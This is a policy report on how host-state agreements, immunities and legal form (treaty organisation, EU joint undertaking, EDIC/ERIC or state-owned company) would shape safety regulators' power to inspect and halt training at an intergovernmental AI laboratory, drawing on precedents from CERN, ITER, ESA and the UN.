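# Host-State Agreements, Immunities and Safety Regulation for an Intergovernmental AI Laboratory

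## What host-state agreements do and why an AI laboratory would need one

A host-state agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and a country where it has its seat or one of its sites. It sets the organisation's legal status in that country, including whether it can be sued, which taxes it pays, who may enter its buildings and which local rules apply inside them. An agreement that covers the organisation's main seat is called a headquarters agreement. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has host-state agreements with France and Switzerland, and the United Nations has one with the United States for its buildings in New York.

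Governments have begun to pool money and computers for shared AI laboratories. Seven European states and the European Commission launched one, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Suppose such a laboratory is training a very capable model, and an inspector from the host country's AI authority concludes that the training run has become dangerous and should stop. If the founders have given the laboratory CERN's legal status, the inspector may not enter without the laboratory's consent, a local judge cannot order the run to stop, and the police cannot go in and switch off the machines. The founders have to decide whether they want this before the laboratory opens, because every later change needs the agreement of the laboratory and often of all its members.

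### Legal personality and the reason for immunity

A treaty organisation is a body that states create by treaty. It has legal personality under international law, so it can own property, sign contracts and conclude treaties in its own name. The founding treaty confers this personality, but local courts and tax offices need rules they can apply under domestic law, and the host state may not be a party to the treaty. For ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) joined the ITER Agreement on Europe's behalf and France did not join separately. ITER explains that France and the organisation therefore signed a headquarters agreement in November 2007. It took effect in April 2008, after the French parliament had approved it and the government had published it.

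An organisation's status can also differ from one member state to the next. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes CERN as having legal personality in all its member states but immunity from legal process in its host countries. Switzerland granted CERN international status in 1955 and France in 1965, when the site expanded across the border. The members did not adopt a protocol to extend that status to other countries until 2004, mainly to ease the movement of staff and equipment and to exempt CERN from taxes and customs duties, according to CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). An AI laboratory with data centres in four countries would face the same issue from the start, because immunity in the country where it has its seat would do little to protect a computing cluster in another country unless that country had also agreed to it.

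The usual reason for a host state to give up power over a building on its own soil is that it would otherwise control what all the members pay for. Its courts could freeze the budget, its tax office could take a share of other countries' contributions, and its police could search the offices during a diplomatic quarrel. In *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection*, CERN radiation-protection staff (Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues, 2016) write that the organisation's immunities exist to keep it independent of its member states and to prevent any one of them from influencing it directly. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), likewise treated immunity as a long-standing practice that serves "the good working of these organisations".

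### The parts of immunity

Immunity comes in several parts, and a draft can grant some and withhold others.

Immunity from jurisdiction means that a state's courts will not hear claims or prosecutions against the organisation. In the Waite and Kennedy case, two men worked at the European Space Operations Centre in Darmstadt, Germany, through outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the European Space Agency (ESA) in the local labour court, arguing that German law on hired-out labour had made them ESA employees. ESA pleaded immunity and the German courts accepted the plea, so they never ruled on whether the men were ESA employees.

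Immunity from execution protects an organisation's property and funds from seizure. Consent to a lawsuit does not normally include consent to seizure, so if the organisation agrees to let a court decide a builder's claim for an unpaid invoice and the builder wins, a bailiff still cannot seize money from the organisation's bank account.

Inviolability bars officials from entering the organisation's premises or searching its archives without its consent. City & State's *Which NYC Buildings Aren't Beholden to City Inspectors?* (2014) reports that, some years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the UN took nine months to let New York's fire inspectors into its headquarters.

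Functional immunity covers only what the organisation's work requires. It protects an official who signs a dismissal letter for the organisation, but not one who knocks down a cyclist while driving on a day off. The distinction is sometimes harder to draw. It came before a German court in 1973 in the *ESOC Official Immunity Case* (published online 2021), where someone had sued an official of the Darmstadt centre over an employment dispute.

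A waiver is the organisation's decision to give up its immunity in a particular case. If a forklift driver at the laboratory injures a visiting electrician, for example, the organisation can waive its immunity and let the local court hear the electrician's claim. Some treaties require a waiver in certain circumstances. ESA's Council must waive immunity when relying on it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests.

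### Bound by a law that nobody can enforce

An organisation with immunity is still subject to the law. Under the 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States, federal, state and local law applies inside the UN's headquarters district, except where it conflicts with a regulation the UN has made under powers the agreement gives it. The agreement also bars American officials from entering the district on duty without the Secretary-General's consent. On this reading, New York's fire code bound the UN, but the city had no legal means of enforcing it there.

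When the inspectors got in, they found 866 violations. Six months later Mayor Michael Bloomberg complained to the UN Secretary-General that the organisation had corrected only 20 percent of them, while the UN's head of management put the figure at 40 percent, as Insurance Journal (2007) reported. No authority could settle the disagreement. The city's strongest leverage was school trips to the UN, which Bloomberg threatened to stop and the city suspended the following September, according to The New York Sun's *City Halts Public School Visits to U.N. Over Safety*. The UN eventually promised to comply with the city's codes, a commitment the City of New York attributes to years of work by several departments. By 2014 firefighters were visiting every month and holding drills with UN staff.

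The story ended well, but slowly, and the outcome depended on goodwill and public embarrassment. With luck, a fire-code violation can go uncorrected for a year without causing harm. But a training run may finish in a few months, so a safety dispute that took a year to resolve could end after the model had already been built.

Domestic regulators can usually make rules, inspect for compliance and force people to obey. The host of a treaty organisation may have only the first of these powers. New York could write its fire code, but it could inspect the UN only by invitation and could not force it to comply. For an AI laboratory, a rule might require training to pause when a model reaches a set level of capability. Inspection would mean reading training logs and testing the unfinished model, and enforcement would mean cutting off the computing power. If a treaty only subjects the laboratory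 to national safety law, the host state has no power to inspect the laboratory or enforce that law.

The three powers need not all go to the same body, and existing organisations divide them differently. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues describe how CERN writes its own radiation-protection rules within a framework set by European directives and the host states' regulations. ITER's site is inviolable, but a separate protocol with France provides for labour inspections there. ESA largely acts as its own safety authority.

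The states that own an immune laboratory can still give it orders. At CERN, each member state has one vote in the Council, which makes most decisions by simple majority and appoints the director-general who manages the laboratory day to day. A similar council could order its director to halt a training run, but the governments making that decision would have paid for the model and would be waiting to receive it.

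### CERN, ITER and ESA

CERN dates from 1954. Its founding Convention gives it the task of helping European countries work together on nuclear physics "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" (quoted in *Towards the European strategy for particle physics*). It gives physicists accelerators that no country would have built alone. In 2024 it had 23 member states, 22 European countries and Israel, according to Chatham House, and more have joined since. France and Switzerland are its host states. Its main hazard is ionising radiation, from the beams and from equipment that the beams have made radioactive. The Convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public, according to the physicist John Ellis in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025). Ellis credits the distance from military research with helping to make CERN a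 global centre. An AI laboratory that meant to keep its models secret could not adopt the publication rule unchanged. In October 2026 CERN agreed with the French company Mistral to develop AI models together, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

ITER is building an experimental reactor at Cadarache to show that fusion can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Its members are China, the European Union (through Euratom), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The ITER Agreement names Euratom as the "host party" and France as the "host state", so the member responsible for providing the site is not the state whose law applies there. The main hazard is radioactivity, both from tritium, a form of hydrogen used as fuel, and from machine parts that neutrons from the reaction will make radioactive. Of the three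 organisations, ITER is the most like an ordinary regulated plant, because it operates under French nuclear safety law.

ESA, which succeeded separate European organisations for space research and launchers, develops satellites, science missions and rockets for 23 member states. Its sites are spread across several host states, with headquarters in Paris, a technical centre in the Netherlands, an operations centre in Darmstadt and a launch site in French Guiana. Its most serious hazards are failed launches and falling debris, which can injure people in non-member countries. An AI laboratory could also harm people outside its member states, probably to a greater degree.

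### What people have meant by a "CERN for AI"

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. States consider sharing one mainly because of the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the largest single training run would cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, up from roughly half a billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster would cost about $20.6 billion. The paper calls these estimates uncertain and cites some much higher forecasts.

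A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough chips. Members will therefore want strong inviolability, since a host that could search the premises could also copy what all the members had paid for. But a safety regime confined to the premises covers only part of the danger, because stolen weights can do harm on another continent. Much of the radioactive material at CERN or ITER, by contrast, stays behind shielding on a known site.

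The phrase "CERN for AI" dates from 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested the idea at a summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre there. People have since used it for quite different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a shared computing cluster for any large research project, a laboratory for public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and a centre for research on controlling AI systems. Chatham House mainly discusses the safety-research version, which might never train a frontier model and would need access to private companies' frontier models.

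Other proposals are more ambitious. A Future of Life Institute (2024) proposal would move frontier training runs into a single facility supervised by a new international agency. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours merging frontier efforts into one highly secure project. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers" (countries with real AI capacity but too little to keep up alone) to build its own competitive models.

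Different versions of an intergovernmental AI laboratory need different legal protection. A safety institute holding other companies' models would most need its archives to be inviolable, and could probably accept local inspectors in its server room. A single facility for all frontier training would concentrate so much power in one country that the other members would be unlikely to let the host's government or courts decide when to shut it down.

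Few proposals for an intergovernmental AI laboratory settle its immunities or who would regulate its safety. Chatham House mentions immunities once, as something that insulates CERN from political pressure, and names no safety regulator. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities spread among the members, each of which would need a host-state agreement, but their memo does not settle immunities or safety jurisdiction. CAIRNE, a group of European AI laboratories, does insist on a treaty. *The European Commission is playing with words*, its article for the news service Science|Business, counts CERN's treaty basis and independence from any single government among the keys to its success.

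The most detailed institutional plan, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, rejects an intergovernmental organisation as too slow to set up and prefers a joint undertaking, a type of body that the EU creates under its own law. Its seven legal requirements cover pay, funding, commercial work, benefit-sharing, public control, non-EU members and speed, but not immunities or an outside safety regulator. The laboratory's leadership and one of its internal boards would draft a safety framework along the lines of the EU's code of practice for AI. A board of member states would approve the framework, and the internal board and the security director would ensure that staff followed it. The institution would therefore hold all three regulatory powers itself, except where outside law applied to it.

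### The order of decisions

A drafter does best to start with the laboratory's legal form, because a treaty organisation can claim immunities that an ordinary company cannot. The immunities come next, because they determine what a regulator can do without the laboratory's consent and so limit the options for who makes the safety rules, who inspects and who can stop a training run. Liability comes last. Someone may be harmed even under a good regulator, and that person will need a court or tribunal that can hear the claim despite the laboratory's immunity. Drafters will probably have to revisit earlier decisions at least once. If the members choose a regulator with power to halt training, they must revise the immunities to include its right of entry.

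## Choosing the laboratory's legal form

Governments that want to own a laboratory together have four realistic options: a treaty organisation, an EU joint undertaking, one of two kinds of consortium under EU law, or an ordinary company with states as shareholders. Founders usually compare them on speed, funding and pay. To judge their effect on safety, it helps to ask which regulator could inspect and penalise the laboratory under each option if the founders wrote nothing about oversight.

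### A treaty organisation

Regulators usually cannot enter a treaty organisation's premises without its consent, because founders tend to copy older agreements that make the premises inviolable. The treaty and the organisation's internal rules govern its affairs. Much of the host state's law also applies, but the host faces the same limits on enforcing it that New York faced at the UN.

These organisations take a long time to create because each state has to ratify the treaty, usually with a vote in parliament. CERN's founders signed its Convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. ESA's Convention took more than five years, from May 1975 to October 1980, although the agency operated provisionally in the meantime. The convention for the SKA Observatory, which is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, was signed in March 2019 and took effect 22 months later,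 in January 2021. These periods don't include the negotiations before signature.

### An EU joint undertaking

The EU creates joint undertakings to run research with member states and companies. Each is set up by a regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission proposes the regulation, and the Council, where national governments sit, adopts it after consulting the European Parliament. EuroHPC in Luxembourg, which acquires supercomputers that national centres operate, is the existing undertaking closest to an AI laboratory.

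The Centre for Future Generations based its preference for a joint undertaking on The Good Lobby's legal comparison of six models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council (which funds basic research), EuroHPC, the EU's research consortia and Imec, a Belgian non-profit. A joint undertaking came out best because it can take public and private money, do commercial work as well as research, and pay profits to its members if its governing board agrees. Its board can consist of governments alone or include companies and foreign partners. The founders also have some freedom over salaries, which matters because AI companies pay far more than public bodies.

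The Centre objects to the delay that a treaty involves. It also objects to the European Research Council's model, because that body cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with private partners. It gives no reasons against a research consortium or Imec's form. The six models do not include the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the form that the founders of the European Future AI Initiative have since chosen.

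The argument that this legal form is quick to set up is weaker than it looks. The Centre counts ten months from the proposal for EuroHPC to its first operations. But the Commission made that proposal in January 2018 and ran the undertaking itself until September 2020, so EuroHPC took 32 months to become independent. Pay is also a problem. EuroHPC adopted the EU's staff rules, and the Centre warns against an AI laboratory doing the same. It cites the European Court of Auditors, which found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. Most EU bodies follow those staff rules, so the founders would have to argue for an exception.

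A joint undertaking would also bring immunities. EuroHPC's founding regulation applies the EU's Protocol on Privileges and Immunities to the undertaking and its staff. The Protocol makes premises and archives inviolable, so a national safety inspector needs the undertaking's consent to enter. It also bars any "administrative or legal measure of constraint" against property unless the EU's Court of Justice authorises it. The undertaking has no general immunity from jurisdiction. The Court of Justice hears most claims for damage, and national courts can hear contract disputes, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice is better off than it would be with a treaty organisation.

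Founders could change this in the regulation by naming inspectors whom the laboratory must admit. A partial precedent is the Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in northern Italy, which holds Italian licences for its old nuclear installations. Without such a clause, most outside pressure would come from the Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. But the Commission would also represent the EU on the laboratory's governing board, so it would be regulating a project it helped to run.

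### The EU's two kinds of consortium

EU law also lets states form a joint body without new legislation. A 2009 regulation created the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) for research facilities. Decision 2022/2481, which set up the EU's Digital Decade programme, added the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) for cross-border digital projects. For either form, the states draft statutes and apply to the Commission, which establishes the consortium by decision. An EDIC needs at least three EU member states. An ERIC needs at least one member state and two other countries that are either EU members or associated with the EU's research programmes.

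The Commission approved the first two EDICs in February 2024, about a year after the Digital Decade decision took effect. One of them, the Alliance for Language Technologies, supports the development of European language models, so states have already used the form for AI.

An EDIC has legal personality, and in every member state it has the widest legal capacity that state's law gives legal entities. It can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. EU law and its own statutes govern its creation and internal workings, and the law of the country where it has its seat applies to matters they don't cover.

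The host state must declare whether it recognises an EDIC as an "international body" for value-added tax and as an "international organisation" for excise duty. If it does, the EDIC can buy goods and services free of those taxes, within limits that its members agree. The labels come from the EU's tax directives and have no effect beyond them. The 2022 decision does not give an EDIC immunity from jurisdiction or execution, or make its premises inviolable. The ERIC regulation likewise offers tax exemptions, along with more freedom in procurement, but no immunity.

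The ordinary regulators of the country where a consortium works can therefore inspect and penalise it as they would a local company. For example, the European Spallation Source in Lund, Sweden, an ERIC since 2015, needs licences from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which also inspects it. The facility is designed to produce neutrons by firing protons at a tungsten target, which makes the target highly radioactive.

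The Commission can also repeal the decision that created a consortium if the consortium seriously breaches the law and does not remedy the breach. Repeal forces the consortium to wind up, which would be far too slow and drastic for a dispute over one training run.

An ERIC's main task must be non-economic, and it may carry out only limited economic activities closely related to that task. An AI laboratory that hoped to fund itself from licence fees for its models would soon reach that limit. The law that created EDICs does not impose this restriction in the same terms.

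### The European Future AI Initiative

The seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit research laboratory based on open science, for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private founding partners have initially committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl.

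The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. GPUs are the chips that train most AI models, and about 11,400 of them running continuously would supply that many hours in a year. The money is small compared with the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations estimates its own proposal would cost over the first three years, although about €25 billion of that would go to data centres.

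The Commission has promised to fast-track approval of an EDIC for the initiative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the expected start of operations as the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the launch. The governments still have to agree on each country's exact contribution, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

The project seems to have grown out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, Bertuzzi reported in February 2026 that the initiative's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. EFAI now has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie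 USA i Chinom* (2026).

Under the EDIC rules, the founders must write statutes that name a seat in one of the participating member states, which will largely determine which national authorities oversee the laboratory. The statutes must also provide for an assembly of members, which takes the main decisions, and a director, who runs the consortium. Companies and non-EU countries can take part if the statutes allow it, but the member states must keep a majority of the votes. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, though it can veto decisions about work funded by centrally managed EU programmes. None of these bodies is an outside safety regulator.

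The founders also need to decide whether the EDIC will employ the researchers and train the models itself, or hold the states' computing time and pass it to a separate non-profit company. In the second case, a regulator would mostly deal with the company, so the EDIC's status would matter much less.

EFAI could also be harder to oversee if it trained a model on a EuroHPC supercomputer. EuroHPC owns all or part of several of Europe's largest public supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. A national regulator could order EFAI to stop the training, since an EDIC has no immunity. But if EFAI ignored the order, the regulator might need the Court of Justice's permission to seal or seize the machine, because the EU's Protocol protects EuroHPC's property. A drafter could avoid this problem by having EuroHPC agree in advance to cut off EFAI's access when a competent regulator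 asks.

Later training might move to AI Gigafactories, very large computing centres that the EU wants to support with public money under Regulation 2026/150. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission expects each centre to need at least €4–5 billion and wants a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Ordinary companies would then run much of the hardware, and national authorities could deal with them directly.

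An EDIC probably suits a laboratory that intends to publish most of its work, because a visiting inspector would see little that the laboratory wanted to keep secret. It suits secret work less well. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a comment on the earlier plan, recommends that the laboratory take on security-sensitive research and warns that its results would attract spies. If EFAI does such research, its members may come to want the inviolability that an EDIC lacks.

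### A company owned by several states

Lawyers can register a company in days or weeks, but governments will need much longer to agree on shares, votes and who gets the results. The host country's company law, the articles of association and any shareholders' agreement govern the company. It has no immunities of its own, and having foreign governments as shareholders does not normally give it any. Courts generally treat a state-owned company as separate from the state, with a narrow exception for acts of governmental authority. The host's regulators can enter, fine and shut down the laboratory under the same laws that apply to a private AI company.

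Governments have used companies for sensitive technology before. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges that enrich uranium, a technology that can also produce material for bombs. Urenco, which does this work, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities. A joint committee of the three governments oversees the company and controls who may receive the technology. National nuclear regulators license the plants in their own countries, including one in New Mexico.

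An AI consortium could copy this division. A committee of member governments would decide who may have the model weights, and each country's regulator would inspect the data centre on its territory. Urenco's arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years, but nuclear regulators have decades of experience and detailed technical standards, and an AI regulator would have much less of both.

Founders can also form a company and obtain some protection for it by agreement. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, is a company limited by shares, founded in 1930. Switzerland granted its charter under an international convention that protects the bank's assets from seizure. A 1987 headquarters agreement makes the bank's premises inviolable and gives the bank immunity from jurisdiction, with some exceptions.

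A company's founders can therefore choose privileges individually. They might ask the host to protect the weights from seizure and exempt the members' contributions from tax, while leaving every safety inspector's powers intact. The host would need a treaty or a domestic law to grant these privileges, and a host in the EU would have to check that the tax exemption was not unlawful state aid.

### The forms compared

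| Form | Founding instrument | Likely time to set up | Governing law | Immunities | Who can inspect and penalise by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Treaty that each state ratifies | One to five years after signature, plus negotiations | The treaty and internal rules; host law with limited enforcement | Usually broad, including inviolable premises | No national regulator without consent |
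| EU joint undertaking | EU regulation under Article 187 | Ten months to legal existence for EuroHPC, 32 to autonomy | EU law; national law for many contracts | Inviolable premises and protected property; no general immunity from jurisdiction | The Commission under EU AI law; national inspectors only with consent |
| EDIC or ERIC | Statutes and a Commission decision | Roughly a year; EFAI hopes for less | EU law and the statutes, then the law of the seat | None; exemptions from some taxes | National regulators where it works; the Commission under EU AI law |
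| Company | Articles of association, sometimes with a treaty | Weeks to register, longer to negotiate | The host's company law | None unless an agreement adds them | The same regulators as for any private company |

On oversight alone, a company or an EDIC is the better starting point, because a regulator with real powers exists from the first day. The founders of a treaty organisation or a joint undertaking have to write those powers in, and may leave them out if negotiations take too long.

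### When a treaty is worth the delay

The best argument for a treaty organisation is that a non-EU country's membership would not depend on its wider relations with the EU. The Centre for Future Generations itself wants founding members from outside the EU, such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland, partly for their researchers and computing. It notes that a joint undertaking can admit them through association with EU research programmes, as EuroHPC did with Britain. But disputes over other matters can hold up that association. Britain was outside Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, from 2021 to 2023 while London and Brussels argued over trade rules for Northern Ireland. A government that had helped to pay for a frontier model would not want to lose access to it over an unrelated dispute.

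Under any EU legal form, EU law would also govern how the laboratory is set up and run, and the Court of Justice would have the final say on what that law means. European governments are used to this, but Japan or South Korea might well object, particularly if they were paying as much as France or Germany. Under a treaty, the members can write the rules together and choose their own way of settling disputes.

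The second argument for a treaty is independence from the host state, which keeps all its usual powers over a company or an EDIC. The host might, for example, use export controls to stop the laboratory from sending the weights to a partner country. A treaty can forbid that and guarantee each member a copy of the weights. Such a guarantee would be hard to enforce against a host government through a shareholders' agreement.

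Founders can start work before a treaty is ratified. The SKA Observatory's predecessor was a British company, founded in 2011, which designed the telescopes while governments negotiated and ratified the treaty. An AI consortium could likewise start as a company and train its first models under the host state's regulator. When the treaty organisation took over, however, its immunities could end the regulator's right to enter a laboratory it had been inspecting for years. The founders could guard against this by agreeing at the outset that the treaty will preserve that right.

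## Writing the immunities and their limits

Founders of a treaty organisation can draw on several existing headquarters agreements when they write their own. CERN's legal service lists nine host-state agreements, including two leases. The main ones are an agreement with the Swiss government (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1955) and a 1965 agreement with France, revised in 1972. ITER has one agreement with France and a long annex on safety. ESA's immunities come from Annex I of its Convention, and the headquarters agreement it signed with France in March 2023 adds detail.

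A host may be able to grant immunities before any agreement exists. Under *Ordonnance 2022-533* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2022), the French government can protect a new international organisation by decree for up to 24 months. It can add up to 12 months if the two sides have concluded an agreement that is not yet in force. An AI laboratory could complete several training runs in those three years, so the founders should settle the right of inspection before they ask for the decree.

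### Premises

Under the inviolability clause in the Swiss agreement, Swiss officials need express consent from the director-general or an authorised representative to enter CERN's land or premises. In 1973, when CERN needed much more land for a new accelerator, the two sides limited the clause to enclosed land and premises and underground installations (Conseil fédéral suisse, *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973*, 1973). Taittinger's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972) describes the same limit in the revised French agreement. Police can therefore presumably enter CERN's unfenced land without consent.

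ESA's agreement with France protects more because its definition of a "site" includes any land, building, part of a building or equipment in France that the agency owns, occupies or uses, even temporarily (Assemblée nationale, *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l'Agence spatiale européenne*, 2023).

Applied to an AI laboratory, ESA's definition would cover a rented hall in a commercial data centre in the host country. The members would gain protection for chips they do not own. But the laboratory could extend its protected area just by signing a lease, and inspectors would lose access to each new room. A safer draft would list the protected buildings in an annex that the host and the laboratory can amend only by agreement.

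ITER's host-state agreement, published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), provides advance consent to some inspections. French authorities and the director-general agree on a programme that sets a minimum and maximum number of visits, some of them unannounced. The agreement initially set five to ten nuclear safety visits a year. The director-general counts as having consented to every visit in the programme, and to further visits when inspectors have found something wrong.

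This wording lets inspectors enter without negotiating at the gate, and it protects the members from daily inspections by the host. An annual quota would suit an AI laboratory less well, because a model can change a great deal between visits. The agreement could instead require a visit before each large training run and whenever a model passes a set level of capability.

### Whether weights and logs are "archives"

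Archive clauses date from when files were kept on paper. The Swiss agreement covers CERN's archives and all documents CERN owns or holds. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* (2004) extends this to documents "in whatever form", wherever they are and whoever holds them. ESA's agreement with France adds computer data, storage media and all the information they contain. ITER's agreement protects "archives and documents" without mentioning computers.

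Model weights are almost certainly archives under ESA's wording, since a file of weights is computer data. They are probably documents under CERN's protocol, although a lawyer could argue that weights are closer to a machine than a record, because people run them to do work. The 1955 wording leaves more room for that argument. Training logs are records in the ordinary sense, so all four texts probably protect them. The older wording therefore protects the logs, which a safety inspector most needs to read, more firmly than the weights, which the members most want to keep secret.

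Weights not covered by the archive clause might still be protected from seizure as the organisation's property. But a court can order someone to hand over a copy without taking the original, and it is unclear whether a ban on seizure prevents that.

A better clause would name the weights, training data, code, logs and test results, and make an exception for safety inspections. Inspectors could read the logs and test the model on the laboratory's own machines, but could not take away a copy of the weights. ITER's annex is a partial precedent, because it requires the organisation to give French authorities its radiation-protection data on request and lets them take their own samples.

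Logs can reveal training methods that the members paid to develop, so inspectors who see them under the exception would need a duty of secrecy. A drafter who copies ESA's phrase about "all the information" should also state that the regulator may use its notes in later proceedings. Otherwise the laboratory could claim that the notes are inviolable.

### Rented servers in other countries

Founders also need to check whether the immunities apply throughout the host state. France's 1965 agreement with CERN covered only the land CERN leased there, according to Taittinger, and the 1972 revision extended CERN's status to the whole country. A laboratory that rents servers 300 kilometres from its seat would need nationwide coverage like that in the 1972 revision.

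The Swiss agreement protects CERN's property "wherever" it is, but it binds only Switzerland, so even this broad wording does not help abroad. Suppose a laboratory with its seat in France rents servers in Canada, which has no agreement with it. A Canadian court could order the cloud company to hand over training logs. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could seize the servers with the weights still on them. The laboratory can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys at its seat, but the weights must be decrypted whenever the model trains or runs.

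CERN's 2004 protocol offers a model for closing this gap. Countries can join the protocol if they are CERN members or have a cooperation or association agreement with CERN, so a country can grant the immunities without becoming a member. An AI consortium could ask every country where it rents computing power to sign a similar protocol. This would take time. CERN's protocol needed twelve ratifications, and the Treaty Database's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* (2004) shows that it was concluded in March 2004 but did not take effect until February 2007. In the meantime, the consortium should keep the weights of its best models in countries that have already agreed to protect them.

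If the laboratory uses a server in a country that has signed no agreement with it, the local regulator keeps its ordinary powers and can order the cloud company to stop serving the laboratory, which is one advantage for safety.

### Lawsuits, seizure and listed exceptions

The 1955 Swiss agreement protects CERN from every form of legal action unless its Council, or someone the Council has authorised, formally waives the immunity. Later agreements grant general immunity and then list exceptions. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which has its seat in Heidelberg and a site in Grenoble, accepted an unusually long list in its agreement with France. The Sénat's *Projet de loi adopté par l'Assemblée nationale* (1976) contains the text, which France published in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret 77-997* (1977).

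| Exception to immunity | CERN in Switzerland, 1955 | CERN protocol, 2004 | ESA, Annex I | EMBL in France, 1976 | ITER in France, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation waives it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents with its vehicles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcing an arbitration award | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seizing wages for an employee's debts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
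| Counterclaims when it sues someone | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Contracts without an arbitration clause | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Under the last exception, French courts can hear disputes over any EMBL contract that lacks an arbitration clause, apart from staff contracts, which have separate rules. This gives EMBL a reason to put the clause in every contract, and it means a supplier can always take a claim to either arbitration or court. The same wording would probably get an AI laboratory better terms from chipmakers and builders, but the laboratory would risk a public court case about its computing whenever someone forgot the clause.

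None of these lists of exceptions includes an order from a safety regulator. If the laboratory's van hits a cyclist, a court can hear the case under most of these agreements, but a regulator that wants a judge to stop a training run has to ask for a waiver of immunity.

The rules on property make this harder. The Swiss agreement forbids any public authority from searching, requisitioning, seizing or otherwise interfering with CERN's property. "Interfering" is broad enough that a host might breach the clause by telling the electricity company to cut off a computing cluster, even if it sent no one into the building.

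An AI agreement could add an exception for orders by a named authority to pause training or disconnect a model, and for the steps needed to carry them out. The members would lose some independence from the host, but they could limit the risk by forbidding the authority to copy or remove the weights, and by making each order lapse after 30 days unless an arbitrator extends it.

Drafters should also state which text prevails when two conflict. Where CERN's 2004 protocol conflicts with a headquarters agreement, the headquarters agreement prevails. The protocol's exception for vehicle accidents may therefore not help someone injured by a CERN van in Geneva. If an AI consortium adds a safety exception in a later protocol, that protocol should override the earlier agreements.

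The clause on publications also needs care. Under CERN's protocol, states may not restrict the circulation of publications and "other information material" that CERN sends or receives in its official work. That suits a physics laboratory that has to publish its results. But an AI laboratory could use the same wording to argue that the host had no right to stop it from releasing its weights openly, even if a regulator considered the model dangerous.

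Under ITER's version, French safety law and the ITER Agreement's rules on peaceful use and non-proliferation still apply. An AI laboratory should probably have a similar provision that lets it publish papers freely but does not exempt model weights from the host's export controls.

### The duty to waive

Agreements that impose a duty to waive immunity differ on whose immunity the duty covers. Under the Swiss agreement, CERN's director-general must waive an official's immunity if it obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm CERN's interests. The Council may waive CERN's own immunity, but the agreement does not require it to. The 2004 protocol is similar. ITER's duty, like ESA's, also covers the organisation's own immunity. It applies only if ITER's council finds that a waiver is compatible with the interests of ITER and its members.

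Under all of these texts, the organisation itself decides whether a court hearing would harm its interests, and a council that has spent billions on a model will easily find that it would. The Swiss agreement lets either side take a dispute about its meaning to a three-member tribunal, but only after direct talks have failed, and training could be over by then.

A deadline would help prevent the council from delaying. For example, it might have ten days to answer a regulator's request for a waiver. Silence after that would count as a waiver, and an arbitrator could review a refusal. Founders who want more certainty can waive immunity in the treaty itself for all proceedings by the named regulator, but the council then couldn't resist a regulator acting in bad faith.

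### Staff

Ordinary staff usually have functional immunity. The Swiss agreement gives CERN's officials and experts immunity for what they do, say and write as part of their jobs. Under the 2004 protocol, this immunity continues after they leave but does not cover traffic offences.

Senior staff often have much broader immunity. In France, the heads of ESA and ITER have the status of a head of a diplomatic mission, which also protects them in their private lives. ESA's agreement gives diplomatic privileges to everyone at or above grade A5 who is neither French nor a permanent resident, with an exception for traffic offences.

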